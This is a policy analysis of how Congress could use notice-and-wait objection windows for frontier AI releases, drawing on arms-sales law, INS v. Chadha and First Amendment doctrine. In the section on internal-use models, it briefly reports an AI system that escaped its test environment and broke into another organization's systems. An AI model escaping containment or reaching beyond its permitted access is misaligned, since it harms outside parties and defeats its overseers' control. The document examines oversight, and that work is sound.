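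The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how the model "is deployed", which may leave a gap. Suppose a developer retrains a model to be much better at hacking and offers it through the same app under the same name. The deployment hasn't obviously changed, so the duty to report would depend on whether the retrained version counts as a new model.

A better test would compare each update with the last version the developer gave notice of. If it compared the update only with the previous month's version, ten small improvements could add up to a large one without any notice. Developers should also have to give notice when they weaken safeguards, but they shouldn't have to wait before strengthening them. In June 2026 Anthropic answered Amazon's report with a new classifier. A 30-day wait before a fix like that would leave users with the weaker safeguards in the meantime.

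Fine-tuning by other companies is harder to handle. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute of their own to pass the threshold, so a company that fine-tunes another firm's model with little compute probably doesn't qualify. New York also leaves out companies that only host other firms' models or build applications on them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Ball's draft instead treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version.

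The European Commission chose a middle course in its July 2025 guidelines. A company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold is 10²⁶. Most fine-tuning needs far less, and removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that threshold.

Thousands of people may fine-tune a popular model, and Congress couldn't review notices from all of them. A more practical rule would require one notice from the original developer before it first lets outsiders fine-tune the model. Legislators could then ask what happens to the safeguards when customers fine-tune it.

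### Published weights

Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so the Commerce Department could not have used its June 12 letter to get Fable 5 withdrawn if Anthropic had published the model's weights.

The FRONTIER Act counts the release of weights as a possible substantial modification, so a developer that had sold access to a model for a year might have to report again before letting people download it. But the developer could publish this report with the weights, when an objection would be too late to help.

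The case for a separate notice with a full waiting period is therefore strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, even if Congress has already seen a notice for the hosted version. The notice should identify the exact version the developer plans to publish, since a late change could make earlier test results useless. A federal rule would have little effect on a foreign laboratory that posts its weights abroad. American developers could fairly complain that they had to wait while a foreign competitor didn't, and Congress would have to weigh that complaint against the risk from the particular model.

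### Models used only inside the company

A trigger based on release misses models that a company never releases. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did that, Congress would get no notice of the most capable models in the country under a release-based rule.

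Internal use can also harm outsiders. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. George Whitesides' office, describes an AI system that escaped its test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another organization's systems. No federal agency had advance visibility into the episode. The bill would let federal evaluators ask developers how much AI research their systems do without human review, but it would work through government testing agreements and would not impose a waiting period.

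California and New York do not count internal use as deployment. Large developers must send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company could therefore use a model internally for almost three months before officials read about it. The summaries are exempt from public records laws, and neither state requires its officials to pass them to legislators. The FRONTIER Act contains a similar quarterly reporting duty.

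A law that required earlier notice would have to define when internal use begins. Developers run unfinished versions of a model throughout training, and a wait before any use would prevent the safety tests that legislators would want to see. The trigger could instead be the first time staff use the model for ordinary work rather than testing. To exclude minor experiments, the rule could apply only to models that beat the developer's last notified model on agreed tests.

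Verification would still depend on employees, auditors or government evaluators with access. From January 2027, New York law bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts. The statement doesn't list models, but officials could start by using it to identify which companies to ask.

### Counting the notices

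The table below lists the changes that five developers, each with revenue above $500 million, make in an imaginary year. A narrow rule requires notice only when a developer first releases a new model above 10²⁶ operations. A broad rule requires notice of every change in the table.

| Event | Assumed number per developer | Total for five | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First release of a new model above 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
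| First release of a new model below that line | 3 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Update to a released model | 12 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Wider access to a released model | 4 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Publication of weights | One each for two developers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Start of internal use of a new large model | 3 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total notices** | | **122** | **10** | **122** |

If each notice opens a 30-day window, Congress would have an average of 0.8 windows open at a time under the narrow rule (10 × 30 ÷ 365) and ten under the broad rule. The narrow figure may be too low, since developers released six models in three months in early 2026. At that rate, there would be 24 releases a year and an average of two open windows.

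The narrow rule would miss both publications of weights and all 15 internal deployments, five of which involve models that never reach the public. The broad rule would catch them, but almost half its notices would be for updates, and a developer that updates its model every month would barely finish one wait before starting the next. Committee staff would probably stop reading most notices even before evaluators fell behind. If the law allowed release by default, an important model could then be released without staff having read its notice.

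A middle rule could cover the ten large releases, the two publications of weights and the 15 internal deployments, plus any update that significantly raises a model's capability. If one update in ten did so, Congress would receive 33 notices a year and have about three windows open at a time. Developers could make the other 89 changes without waiting and record them in a monthly log, which committee staff could check for changes that should have had their own notice.

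## Choosing who may object, and the constitutional limits

The Constitution doesn't allow Congress to let one committee or one chamber stop an AI release by majority vote, which would be the simplest way to give legislators power over releases. Congress wrote powers of this kind, known as legislative vetoes, into hundreds of laws from 1932 onward, but the Supreme Court ruled them unconstitutional in 1983. Almost every lawful alternative gives the president a part in the decision, so an objection window's value to legislators depends heavily on whether the president wants the release to happen.

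### Why one chamber cannot hold a veto

Jagdish Rai Chadha stayed in the United States after his student visa expired in 1972. An immigration judge, acting under the attorney general's authority, suspended his deportation, but the law let either chamber of Congress overrule that decision within a set period. In December 1975, days before the period ended, the House did so for Chadha and five other people. It acted without a printed text, a debate or a recorded vote.

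In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the House had acted unlawfully. The House's vote was an act of legislation because it changed the "legal rights, duties, and relations" of people outside Congress, including Chadha, who could have stayed in the country without it. Legislation must pass both chambers and go to the president, who may sign or veto it. One chamber can act alone with legal force in only four matters, which concern impeachments, appointments and treaties.

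Two weeks later the Court struck down a veto that required both chambers' approval but bypassed the president. Seating legislators on a review board doesn't work either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026). Congress once gave a board of nine of its members a veto over plans for Washington's airports, and the Court struck that down in 1991. Congress then limited the board to recommending changes and delaying plans, but a federal appeals court rejected that version too.

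Congress has nevertheless kept writing legislative vetoes into law. By one count, it enacted nearly 1,000 between the 1983 ruling and the end of 2013. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* argues that those held by committees still work. Agencies often comply because they need the same committees to approve their budgets. AI developers don't depend on annual appropriations, so an unenforceable committee objection would probably matter less to OpenAI than to the Commerce Department.

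An unlawful veto can also backfire, because courts usually strike down the veto and leave the rest of the law in force. If Congress let Commerce clear AI releases subject to a committee veto, Commerce could end up with the power and no check on it. Drafters can prevent this with a clause that cancels the agency's power if a court strikes down the veto.

### Why a fixed wait survives

In *Chadha*, the Court distinguished the House's veto from "report and wait" provisions, which are notify-and-wait rules in which Congress is the body notified. The Court had accepted one in *Sibbach v. Wilson & Co.* (1941), where the law behind new federal court rules required that they be reported to Congress and wait until the end of a full session before taking effect. Such a wait is lawful because both chambers and the president agreed to it in the original statute. To stop a reported plan, Congress must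 pass another law.

Congress has formally blocked a proposal at least once. In March 1973 it passed a law suspending proposed rules of evidence for the federal courts, and it enacted revised rules in 1975. But the proposal came from the judiciary, so the president had much less reason to defend it than he would have to defend an arms sale.

*Sibbach* also shows a risk in Congress letting the objection period run out. The majority treated Congress's silence as a sign that the rules fitted its policy. Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting with three colleagues, replied that, given how Congress works, to infer approval from inaction was "to appeal to unreality". A developer sued over a harmful model could point out that Congress had 30 days to object and didn't. A statute should therefore say that silence is not approval.

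Whether Congress can extend a wait by its own vote is less certain. A 2017 law on Russia sanctions sets a 30-day waiting period and extends it if both chambers pass a resolution of disapproval, to give the president time to consider the resolution and Congress time to override a veto. The Supreme Court has never ruled on an extension like this.

Lower courts have ruled differently on related delays. Two appeals courts accepted a pause on disputed government contracts while the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, reviews them. A losing bidder triggers that pause, and the agency can override it if the need is urgent. The court that rejected the second airport board objected that the board itself decided when to impose a delay and that the airport authority could not bypass it.

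A clause letting a committee add 30 days to the waiting period for an AI release would look much more like the airport board's power. It would also directly change a private company's right to sell its product. A longer period set in the statute would be constitutionally safer.

### Four lawful designs

Under a **joint resolution of disapproval**, the release goes ahead unless Congress passes a law against it. The Congressional Review Act works this way for federal regulations. Agencies send new rules to Congress, major rules generally wait 60 days to take effect, and Congress can consider a disapproval resolution under faster procedures. Congress has used the act to overturn rules made under a previous president, when the new president had no reason to protect them.

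Fast-track procedures can limit debate, pull a resolution out of a committee that ignores it and avoid a Senate filibuster. An AI statute would need them, since 30 days is very short for ordinary legislation. But the U.S. House of Representatives treats these procedures as part of its own rules, which it may change at any time, so a House majority that wanted to protect a release could vote to set them aside.

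If the law requires a **joint resolution of approval**, the release stays barred until Congress passes a law allowing it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, an agreement to share civilian nuclear technology with another country takes effect after a review period unless Congress disapproves it, provided the agreement meets all the law's nonproliferation conditions. If the president has exempted the agreement from a condition, Congress must approve it. An AI statute could similarly require approval only when a developer asks to skip a mandatory safety test.

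Requiring Congress to approve every release would probably overload it. Starting in 1948, both chambers had to approve each suspended deportation, and within a year the House Judiciary Committee reported that the system was "not workable". Congress faced thousands of cases a year, far more than the 33 notices in the example above. But even a few dozen bills would compete with everything else on the calendar, and an unrelated budget fight could delay a developer's release for months.

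The constitutionality of approval resolutions is also disputed. Republicans have repeatedly proposed the REINS Act, which would require Congress to approve major regulations. Critics argue that it would revive the one-chamber veto, since either chamber could block a regulation by refusing to vote for it. Supporters reply that Congress would only be declining to pass a law. The critics' argument is weaker for AI if Congress itself bans certain releases and lifts the ban case by case, and stronger if an agency can approve a model but Congress must then confirm the approval.

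An agency such as CAISI could examine the model and send any objection, with reasons, to the developer and Congress. The developer could still release the model when the wait ended, unless Congress passed a law to stop it. Legislators would have an expert assessment to act on, but the agency might hesitate to object to a release that the president wanted.

Congress's own audit office would be freer to object. It already reviews contract disputes, and its head, the Comptroller General, must report to Congress when an agency doesn't follow the office's recommendation. A similar review of AI models would also have to be advisory, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws.

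Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators wanted to give the federal government the power to block unsafe models. If a statute also let Congress lift a block, Congress would have to do so by joint resolution, which a president whose own officials had imposed the block would probably veto.

Congress would gain more from a block that expired after, say, 60 days unless a new law extended it. The president would then need votes in both chambers to keep a model off the market beyond that. This would give legislators influence over a long block, but it wouldn't help them start one. In *Chadha*, the Court listed time limits on delegated powers among the controls that Congress may lawfully use.

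### The veto arithmetic

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. A veto therefore stands if either 34 senators or 146 representatives vote to sustain it. Absences lower these numbers slightly.

Passing a resolution takes 51 votes in the Senate, counting the vice president's vote in a tie, and 218 in the House. Overriding a veto takes 16 more votes in the Senate and 72 more in the House. If the president's party holds 53 Senate seats and all 47 other senators vote to override, 20 members of the president's party would still have to join them.

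The table shows how these numbers affect each design if the president signs the resolutions he or she agrees with and vetoes the others. "Majority" means 51 senators and 218 representatives, and "two-thirds" means 67 and 290.

| Design | If Congress does nothing | President favors the release | President opposes the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution of disapproval | Release goes ahead | Two-thirds to stop it | Majority to stop it |
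| Resolution of approval | Release stays barred | Majority to allow it | Two-thirds to allow it |
| Agency objection with report | Release goes ahead | Two-thirds to stop it | Majority to stop it |
| Agency block Congress can lift | Release stays barred if the agency blocked it | Agency unlikely to block it | Two-thirds to lift the block |

An approval requirement gives legislators the most leverage against a president who favors a release, because either chamber can block it by withholding consent, leaving the president nothing to veto. But the requirement also strengthens a president who opposes a release. The Congressional Research Service considers vetoes of approval resolutions unlikely because the executive usually made the proposal being approved. With AI, however, a company makes the proposal, and a president in a dispute with that company could veto the approval. If 34 senators backed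 the veto, the model would stay off the market even if most of Congress wanted it released.

### When a legislative objection adds to executive power

If the president favors the release, a disapproval resolution will rarely become law, because 34 senators are enough to sustain a veto. Legislators can still hold a hearing, force a recorded vote and make the launch politically damaging. A developer might agree to a smaller first group of users to avoid this, but one that is sure of the president's support has little reason to concede much.

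If the president opposes a release and has the legal power to stop it, the administration can act alone, as Commerce did with its export control letter in June 2026. A resolution would then mainly remove doubts about the block's legal basis. It would also make the block harder to undo, because officials could not lift it in a private deal with the company.

Congress can contribute the most when the president opposes a release but has no clear power to stop it. Commerce's letter, for example, applied only to foreign nationals, but a resolution signed by the president could cover everyone. The resolution would need only ordinary majorities, and the window would give Congress time to pass it before the release.

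A president may also be undecided, or prefer to leave a difficult decision to someone else. While Congress is in session, a bill becomes law if the president neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days, not counting Sundays. A president who thought a model might be dangerous but didn't want to fight its developer could let a resolution become law this way. Legislators would probably have the most leverage in these cases, since modest pressure from Congress might decide the outcome.

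If the objection window opened before an agency had publicly cleared the model, the president would be freer to accept an objection, but legislators wouldn't have the agency's test results. A drafter could require the agency to send Congress those results without an official verdict on the release.

### Singling out one developer

Unlike the arms sales law, an AI law would restrict a private company, which could sue. *Chadha* would be little obstacle to a fixed wait for every large developer, since companies planning mergers already wait under a similar rule. A law aimed at one company's model would face more serious legal objections.

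The Constitution forbids Congress from passing a bill of attainder, a law that punishes an identified person or group without a trial. A resolution against a particular release would identify the developer, and losing the release could cost the developer a great deal of money. In *Chadha*, the Court left open whether Congress could pass a law to deport one named person. It quoted Attorney General Robert Jackson, who in 1940 had attacked a bill of that kind as a departure from "unbroken American practice and tradition". Justice Lewis Powell, who agreed with the result, thought the House had wrongly acted as a court by deciding the rights of specific people.

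The best reply is that a law must punish its target to be an attainder, and holding back a dangerous product is prevention. In 2024 Congress passed a law that named TikTok and required its Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban. A federal appeals court rejected TikTok's attainder claim later that year. The owner could avoid the ban by selling, and an AI resolution would be legally safer if it also offered a way out, such as letting the developer release the model after fixing a stated problem.

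Congress can also write the exact wording of future resolutions into the statute, so that nobody can add accusations against the company. It can't control what members say in debate, and a speech about punishing a developer would help that developer in court. Congress could avoid much of the problem by voting on general rules instead, such as changes to the definition of a covered model.

### Model releases as speech

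American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that stop speech before it happens. When the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, the justices whose votes decided the case required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A developer could argue that a model is expression and that an objection window is a system for censoring it.

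*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not weights. It compares weights to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs. In a 1999 encryption case, a federal appeals court distinguished object code from the source code that programmers read, though that decision isn't binding precedent. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people use models to produce. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the status of weights unclear but still recommends including First Amendment protections in any licensing system.

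If model releases do count as speech, a system of official approval can still be lawful. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts have required:

- clear standards for granting or refusing permission
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

Mark and Scher argue that a government approval scheme for AI could meet these conditions, but Mark works for an AI safety group and Scher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants strict limits on AI development. Their argument concerns agencies, whereas Congress can reject a release without applying any standard or carrying any burden of proof. A resolution against one model would forbid a particular publication by statute, which fits their definition of a classic prior restraint, the kind that courts almost never allow.

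Congress would have a better chance in court if its resolution concerned what a model does rather than the content of its output. Courts have often upheld restrictions based on how software functions, and they apply an easier test to laws that don't target particular ideas. A resolution against a model that can break into corporate networks by itself might pass that test. One against a model that gives users instructions for making a pathogen might face the harder test, under which the law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Supreme Court has accepted national security as such an interest without proof of an imminent attack. In 2010 it let the government forbid a group from training terrorist organizations in peaceful conflict resolution. A resolution that followed complaints about a chatbot's political opinions would probably fail.

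A developer's free speech claim is probably strongest when it wants to publish a model's weights, because publication is closer to printing a book than to selling access to a service. But the government can also show irreparable harm most easily in this case, since nobody can recall the copies. It would still need test results showing that the danger was direct and immediate.

The government would also have to show that blocking a release could achieve something. In 1979 a judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information. A court might doubt that blocking a model would help if people could already download an equally capable one from a foreign laboratory.

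### A hearing before a block

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking away liberty or property "without due process of law". A developer that has signed contracts and announced a launch date could argue that it is entitled to a hearing before anyone stops the release. A fixed wait raises little difficulty because it applies to every covered developer and depends on no disputed facts. Blocking a single model usually involves a factual dispute, such as whether a safeguard works.

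Mark and Scher think the due process risk of an approval scheme is negligible, but advise legislators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A statute could provide that a developer has no right to release a finished model until the waiting period ends. This would weaken a claim over a missed launch more than a claim over a model the government withdrew from sale.

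Congress doesn't normally owe anyone a hearing before it passes a law, but it can handle individual cases badly, as the House did when it passed its resolution against Chadha without printing or debating it. The most practical protection is for an agency to hear the developer before Congress votes. The agency would disclose its unclassified evidence and let the developer answer it, as a federal appeals court required for a foreign investor in the 2014 Ralls case. If the agency disclosed its evidence on day 10 of a 30-day window and the developer had five days to reply, Congress would have only 15 days left to pass a resolution through both chambers.

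## Using a 30-day window: Congress and arms sales

Since 1974 the executive branch has had to notify Congress of major arms sales and wait before completing them. Congress has never stopped a sale by enacting a resolution against it. But presidents have dropped weapons from a package, postponed a sale and made written promises after legislators objected. These episodes are the best evidence of how much leverage an objection window gives legislators.

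### The steps of a notified sale

Congressional committees usually learn of a sale before the law requires notice. In a February 1976 letter, the Defense Department promised to give Congress classified advance notice of sales. Under the State Department's 2012 version of this practice, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee learn of a sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, depending on the weapon and the buyer, according to the Congressional Research Service. During this stage, members ask questions in confidence, and a committee leader can place an informal hold.

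The formal notice under section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act goes to the Speaker of the House and the same two committees. It starts the 30-day wait, or a 15-day wait for NATO members and the five other close partners. Counting the informal stage, the committees may have 50 to 70 days to study a sale to any other country. Only sales at or above the thresholds in the table, which are current as of August 2024, need a notice.

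| What the buyer gets | Close partners (15 days) | Other buyers (30 days) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Major defense equipment | $25 million | $14 million |
| Other defense articles or services | $100 million | $50 million |
| Design and construction, in government-to-government sales | $300 million | $200 million |
| Firearms, in sales by companies | $1 million | $1 million |

Congress set the $14 million and $50 million thresholds in 1981. Inflation has since pushed sales that are much smaller in real terms above them, so a notification rule with a fixed dollar threshold gradually becomes broader.

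The window runs in calendar days, including days when Congress is in recess. An administration that gives notice at the start of August can use up most of the window while members are away.

A resolution of disapproval moves through the Senate under special rules:

1. The Foreign Relations Committee has ten days to report on the resolution after a senator introduces it.
2. If the committee misses the deadline, a senator who favors the resolution can move to take it out of the committee's hands, with one hour of debate. For government-to-government sales to close partners, a senator can do this after five days.
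3. Senators can then vote to take up the resolution and debate it for no more than ten hours. Nobody may amend it.

The House has no equivalent of the second step. A resolution gets priority on the House floor only after the Foreign Affairs Committee reports it, so a committee majority that supports the sale can deny the resolution priority by not reporting it.

Even with these rules, 30 days is tight. Suppose a senator introduces a resolution the day after the notice, the committee does nothing, and the Senate passes the resolution on day 12. If the House passes it on day 15, the president can hold it for ten days, not counting Sundays, and veto it around day 26. Both chambers then have about four days to override the veto. In a 15-day window, Congress would almost certainly run out of time.

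In the 1986 dispute over missiles for Saudi Arabia, the Senate and House voted to block the sale 28 and 29 days after the notice. Reagan vetoed the resolution on day 43, and the Senate held its override vote on day 58, four weeks after the waiting period ended.

Congress can still legislate to stop a sale after the 30-day window ends, because weapons usually take a long time to arrive. Until delivery, it can pass an ordinary law or attach a ban to a spending bill. The Congressional Research Service sees advantages in acting before the government signs the contract, because a later ban may do more damage to relations with the buyer and the United States may owe money for breaking the agreement. Congress would have no similar opportunity to stop delivery of published model weights after their release, because release and delivery happen at the same moment.

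Section 36 also contains two less familiar duties that drafters could borrow. If the chair and the senior minority member of either committee ask, the president must give them another 30 days' notice before the weapons ship. If the seller improves a weapon beyond the capability described in the original notice, the president must report the upgrade at least 45 days before delivery. Large upgrades need a new notice and a new window. That gives drafters a precedent for comparing each AI model update with the last notified version.

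### Fifty years of resolutions

By May 6, 2022, members of Congress had introduced 274 resolutions against arms sales, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint Resolutions of Disapproval Under the Arms Export Control Act* (2022). Of these, 172 were concurrent resolutions, which need a majority in both chambers but do not go to the president. The other 102 were joint resolutions. Congress amended the arms sales law in February 1986, after the *Chadha* ruling, to use joint resolutions instead of concurrent ones. Senators have introduced more joint resolutions since the 2022 count, but in its August 2024 report on the procedure, the Service still found no sale that Congress had blocked with one.

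The count greatly overstates how often Congress has tried to stop a sale. Senators introduced 61 of the 172 concurrent resolutions on a single day, September 7, 1976, including separate resolutions against bombs for Israel, tanks for South Korea and missiles for Norway. Only three of the 172 left committee, and one got a floor vote in both chambers.

Only 25 of the 274 resolutions cited the part of the law that covers direct sales by American companies to foreign buyers, so Congress has had little practice at objecting to a private company's deal. These are the arms sales most like a model release.

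One joint resolution did become law, in 1985. It concerned a proposed sale to Jordan, and Reagan postponed the sale until at least early 1986. Congress had asked for a delay, which a president can accept more easily than a blocked sale. A president who would not sign an outright ban on an AI release might likewise sign a resolution requiring 60 more days of testing.

### The closest votes

The table shows the votes that came closest to blocking a sale and some later votes. The first figure is always the number of votes against the sale.

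| Year | Sale | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | AWACS radar aircraft and other equipment for Saudi Arabia | House 301–111, Senate 48–52 |
| 1986 | Missiles for Saudi Arabia | Senate 73–22, House 356–62, Senate override 66–34 |
| 2017 | Guided munitions for Saudi Arabia | Senate 47–53 |
| 2019 | Guided munitions for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Senate 53–45, House 238–190, Senate override 45–40 |
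| 2020 | F-35 fighters for the United Arab Emirates | Senate 47–49 |
| November 2024 | Mortar rounds for Israel | Senate 19–78 |
| July 2025 | Rifles for Israel | Senate 27–70 |

The AWACS vote took place under the old law, when a majority in both chambers was enough to block a sale. After the House passed a resolution against the sale on October 14, 1981, Reagan sent Congress a series of written commitments about the sale. The Senate then rejected the resolution on October 28. Three more votes for it would have stopped the sale. In 1985, Congress made the commitments binding with a law requiring the president to certify, before the aircraft were delivered, that they had been met.

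The Saudi missile sale was the first major test of the new law. Both chambers voted against it by well over two-thirds, which would have blocked the sale under the old rule. Reagan vetoed the resolution and removed the Stingers, shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, from the sale. When the Senate voted on overriding the veto, opposition to the sale fell from 73 votes to 66, one short of the number needed, and support rose from 22 to 34. Some of the new supporters had missed the first vote, but the concession probably decided the result. Saudi Arabia received the Sidewinder and Harpoon missiles.

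In 2019 Congress objected to 22 transfers at once. The Senate passed a resolution against each, and the House passed three of those resolutions, which President Trump vetoed on July 24. The Senate's attempt to override the veto of the main munitions resolution got 45 votes, 12 short of the 57 needed with 85 senators voting. Because the margin was so wide, Trump didn't need to make a concession comparable to the Stingers, and he made none.

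These cases suggest that legislators get concessions when the president might lose. Defeating the president took 51 senators in 1981, but a president willing to use the veto can now proceed with the support of 34. The 2024 and 2025 votes on Israel were too lopsided to threaten a sale, although the rise from 19 votes for blocking to 27 may have led the administration and the Israeli government to expect more opposition in the future.

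A developer with the president's support would make the same calculation and concede only as much as it took to keep 34 senators.

### Informal holds

Holds happen at the informal stage, before any of this voting starts. A State Department official told a House subcommittee in 2017 that this stage lets committees raise concerns "in a confidential process" and have them addressed, which protects relations with the buyer.

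One well-documented hold began in June 2018, when Robert Menendez, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, refused to clear a sale of guided munitions to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Although Menendez was in the minority, his hold delayed the sale for about eleven months without a vote. The administration bypassed it by declaring an emergency in May 2019. A single legislator had delayed the sale much longer than the statute provides, but could not block it permanently.

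Congress's leverage over the sale of F-16 fighters to Pakistan came from its control of military aid. An attempt to force a vote on a resolution against the sale failed in March 2016, but legislators also objected to letting Pakistan pay with American military aid. In May a State Department spokesperson cited those objections and said the United States had told Pakistan to use its own money. Pakistan didn't accept the offer by the deadline, so it expired later that month. The objection window had little to do with this result, since legislators could have withheld the aid without one.

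The Congressional Research Service concludes that strong opposition during consultations has affected "the timing and the composition of some arms sales", but does not estimate how many. The 1981 and 1986 concessions are the best evidence because the dates and the changes are public. For most holds, only the committees and the State Department know what a member asked for and what the department changed.

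Holds would probably not work as well for AI releases. The State Department has to return to the same committees with its next sale, its budget and its nominees, so ignoring them has consequences. A frontier developer might return with several notices a year, and would have some reason to stay on good terms with a committee chair. But it could also take its complaint to the White House, to other members or to the public. The developer would also resist an open-ended hold much more strongly, because its customers can quickly switch to a competitor, while a foreign government waiting for missiles usually can't.

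A hold also gives one legislator power over a company without a vote, a published reason or an end date. A chair could use it to get safer release terms or a data center for the home state. A statute that created an informal stage could limit each request for delay to a fixed number of days and require the committee to publish the request after the release.

### What the voting record leaves out

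The votes in the table mostly involve disputes in which neither side would compromise, so they are not a random sample of arms sales. By law, the president gives formal notice only after deciding to go ahead with a sale. By then, the administration has usually used the informal stage to address the objections it was willing to meet.

Suppose the executive plans 200 arms sales in a year and committee leaders strongly object to 20 of them. If their holds work, the executive might drop or change 12 of the 20 and notify Congress of the other eight because it expects to win any vote. If the executive instead ignores every objection, it notifies Congress of all 20 unchanged. If Congress blocks nothing in either case, the number of successful resolutions is zero both times, even though legislators stopped or changed 12 sales in the first case.

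Members also sometimes force a vote they know they will lose, to state a position or to put colleagues on record. A long list of failed resolutions therefore doesn't show that legislators tried hard to block each sale or that they had no influence.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare each plan that entered informal review with the resulting sale, and see whether the changes followed a member's request. They could also check whether sales to the same country changed more under a hostile committee chair than under a friendly one. The State Department has most of the necessary dates, but much of the early material is classified. An AI statute could avoid this problem by requiring the developer to file a release plan at the start of the informal stage and a list of changes at the end, with both published later.

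### Ways around the window

The simplest way for a president to avoid the waiting period is to declare an emergency. The president must give a detailed justification in the formal notice, but doesn't need anyone outside the executive branch to accept it. Before 2019, presidents had used this power for sales to Israel, Kuwait, North Yemen and Saudi Arabia.

On May 24, 2019, Secretary of State Michael Pompeo used the emergency exception for 22 pending transfers to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They included an agreement to make parts in Saudi Arabia for guided bombs. A new production arrangement is unlikely to help in an emergency that can't wait 30 days, so the case suggests that the emergency requirement does little to constrain a president. Congress voted weeks later, when the executive was already free to proceed.

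Pompeo's successors have used the power more narrowly but fairly often:

- Antony Blinken declared emergencies for ammunition for Ukraine in April 2022, for tank and artillery ammunition for Israel in two notices in December 2023, and for missile and rocket systems for Ukraine in April and May 2024.
- Marco Rubio declared one in March 2025 to speed up about $4 billion in arms for Israel.

Ukraine and Israel were both at war when Blinken acted, so these cases fit the purpose of the exception better than the Saudi production agreement did. A separate waiver in the Foreign Assistance Act lets the president set aside the arms sales law for up to $750 million in cash sales a year, with a limit of $500 million for any one country.

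An administration can also keep sales below the notification thresholds. The State Department's inspector general found that the department had approved 4,221 below-threshold transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since January 2017, worth an estimated $11.2 billion. They averaged about $2.7 million, far below even the $14 million threshold, so most were probably ordinary small orders rather than large sales split into pieces. Still, Congress had no formal chance to object to any of them, and together they were worth more than most sales it does review. A rule that added up a buyer's orders over a year would cover both small orders and split sales.

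The executive can also ignore a hold, because only custom requires it to respect one. In February 2025 the State Department formally notified Congress of more than $7 billion in weapons sales to Israel while Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was still refusing to clear them. The Stimson Center has warned about this kind of executive disregard for the review process. Holds have been most useful to legislators under administrations that chose to respect them, and the more a president wants a sale, the more reason he has to ignore a hold on it.

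An AI statute may still need an emergency exception. During a large cyberattack, for example, defenders might need a new model before the 30 days were up. The exception could allow access only for named defenders, for a few weeks, and still require the full wait before a public launch. The statute should also say who may invoke the exception. If only the president can, the executive gains another favor to grant a developer.

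### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress is already considering a bill that would apply the arms sales procedure to AI chips. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, as the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to China. The bill would cover chips at least as capable as Nvidia's H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) endorsed the bill, describing its process as the same one Congress has used for arms sales since 1976.

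The original text of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) requires the Commerce Department to send two committees a copy of each license application at least 30 days before approving it. The rule covers buyers located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. The department must identify the buyer and the number of chips, certify that the license has enforceable safeguards against military use, and supply the analysis behind its certifications. If Congress enacts a joint resolution within the 30 days, the department may not issue the license.

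This version closes several of the gaps in the arms sales law. It has no emergency waiver. It also sets no minimum value, so the department couldn't avoid notice by splitting a large order, and it bans general licenses, which would let the department approve many exports at once. But it copies the arms sales law's weaker House procedure along with its Senate procedure, which includes a way to force a resolution out of committee.

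The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on January 21, 2026, as Lawfare reported. The committee's text also banned sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026).

Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) describes the arguments on both sides. Supporters of the bill argued that China admits it can't beat the United States in AI without better chips. Opponents replied that the permitted chips were not the most advanced, and that selling them kept China dependent on American technology. Both arguments are about whether China should get the chips at all. A legislator could accept the opponents' argument and still want 30 days to examine a particular license.

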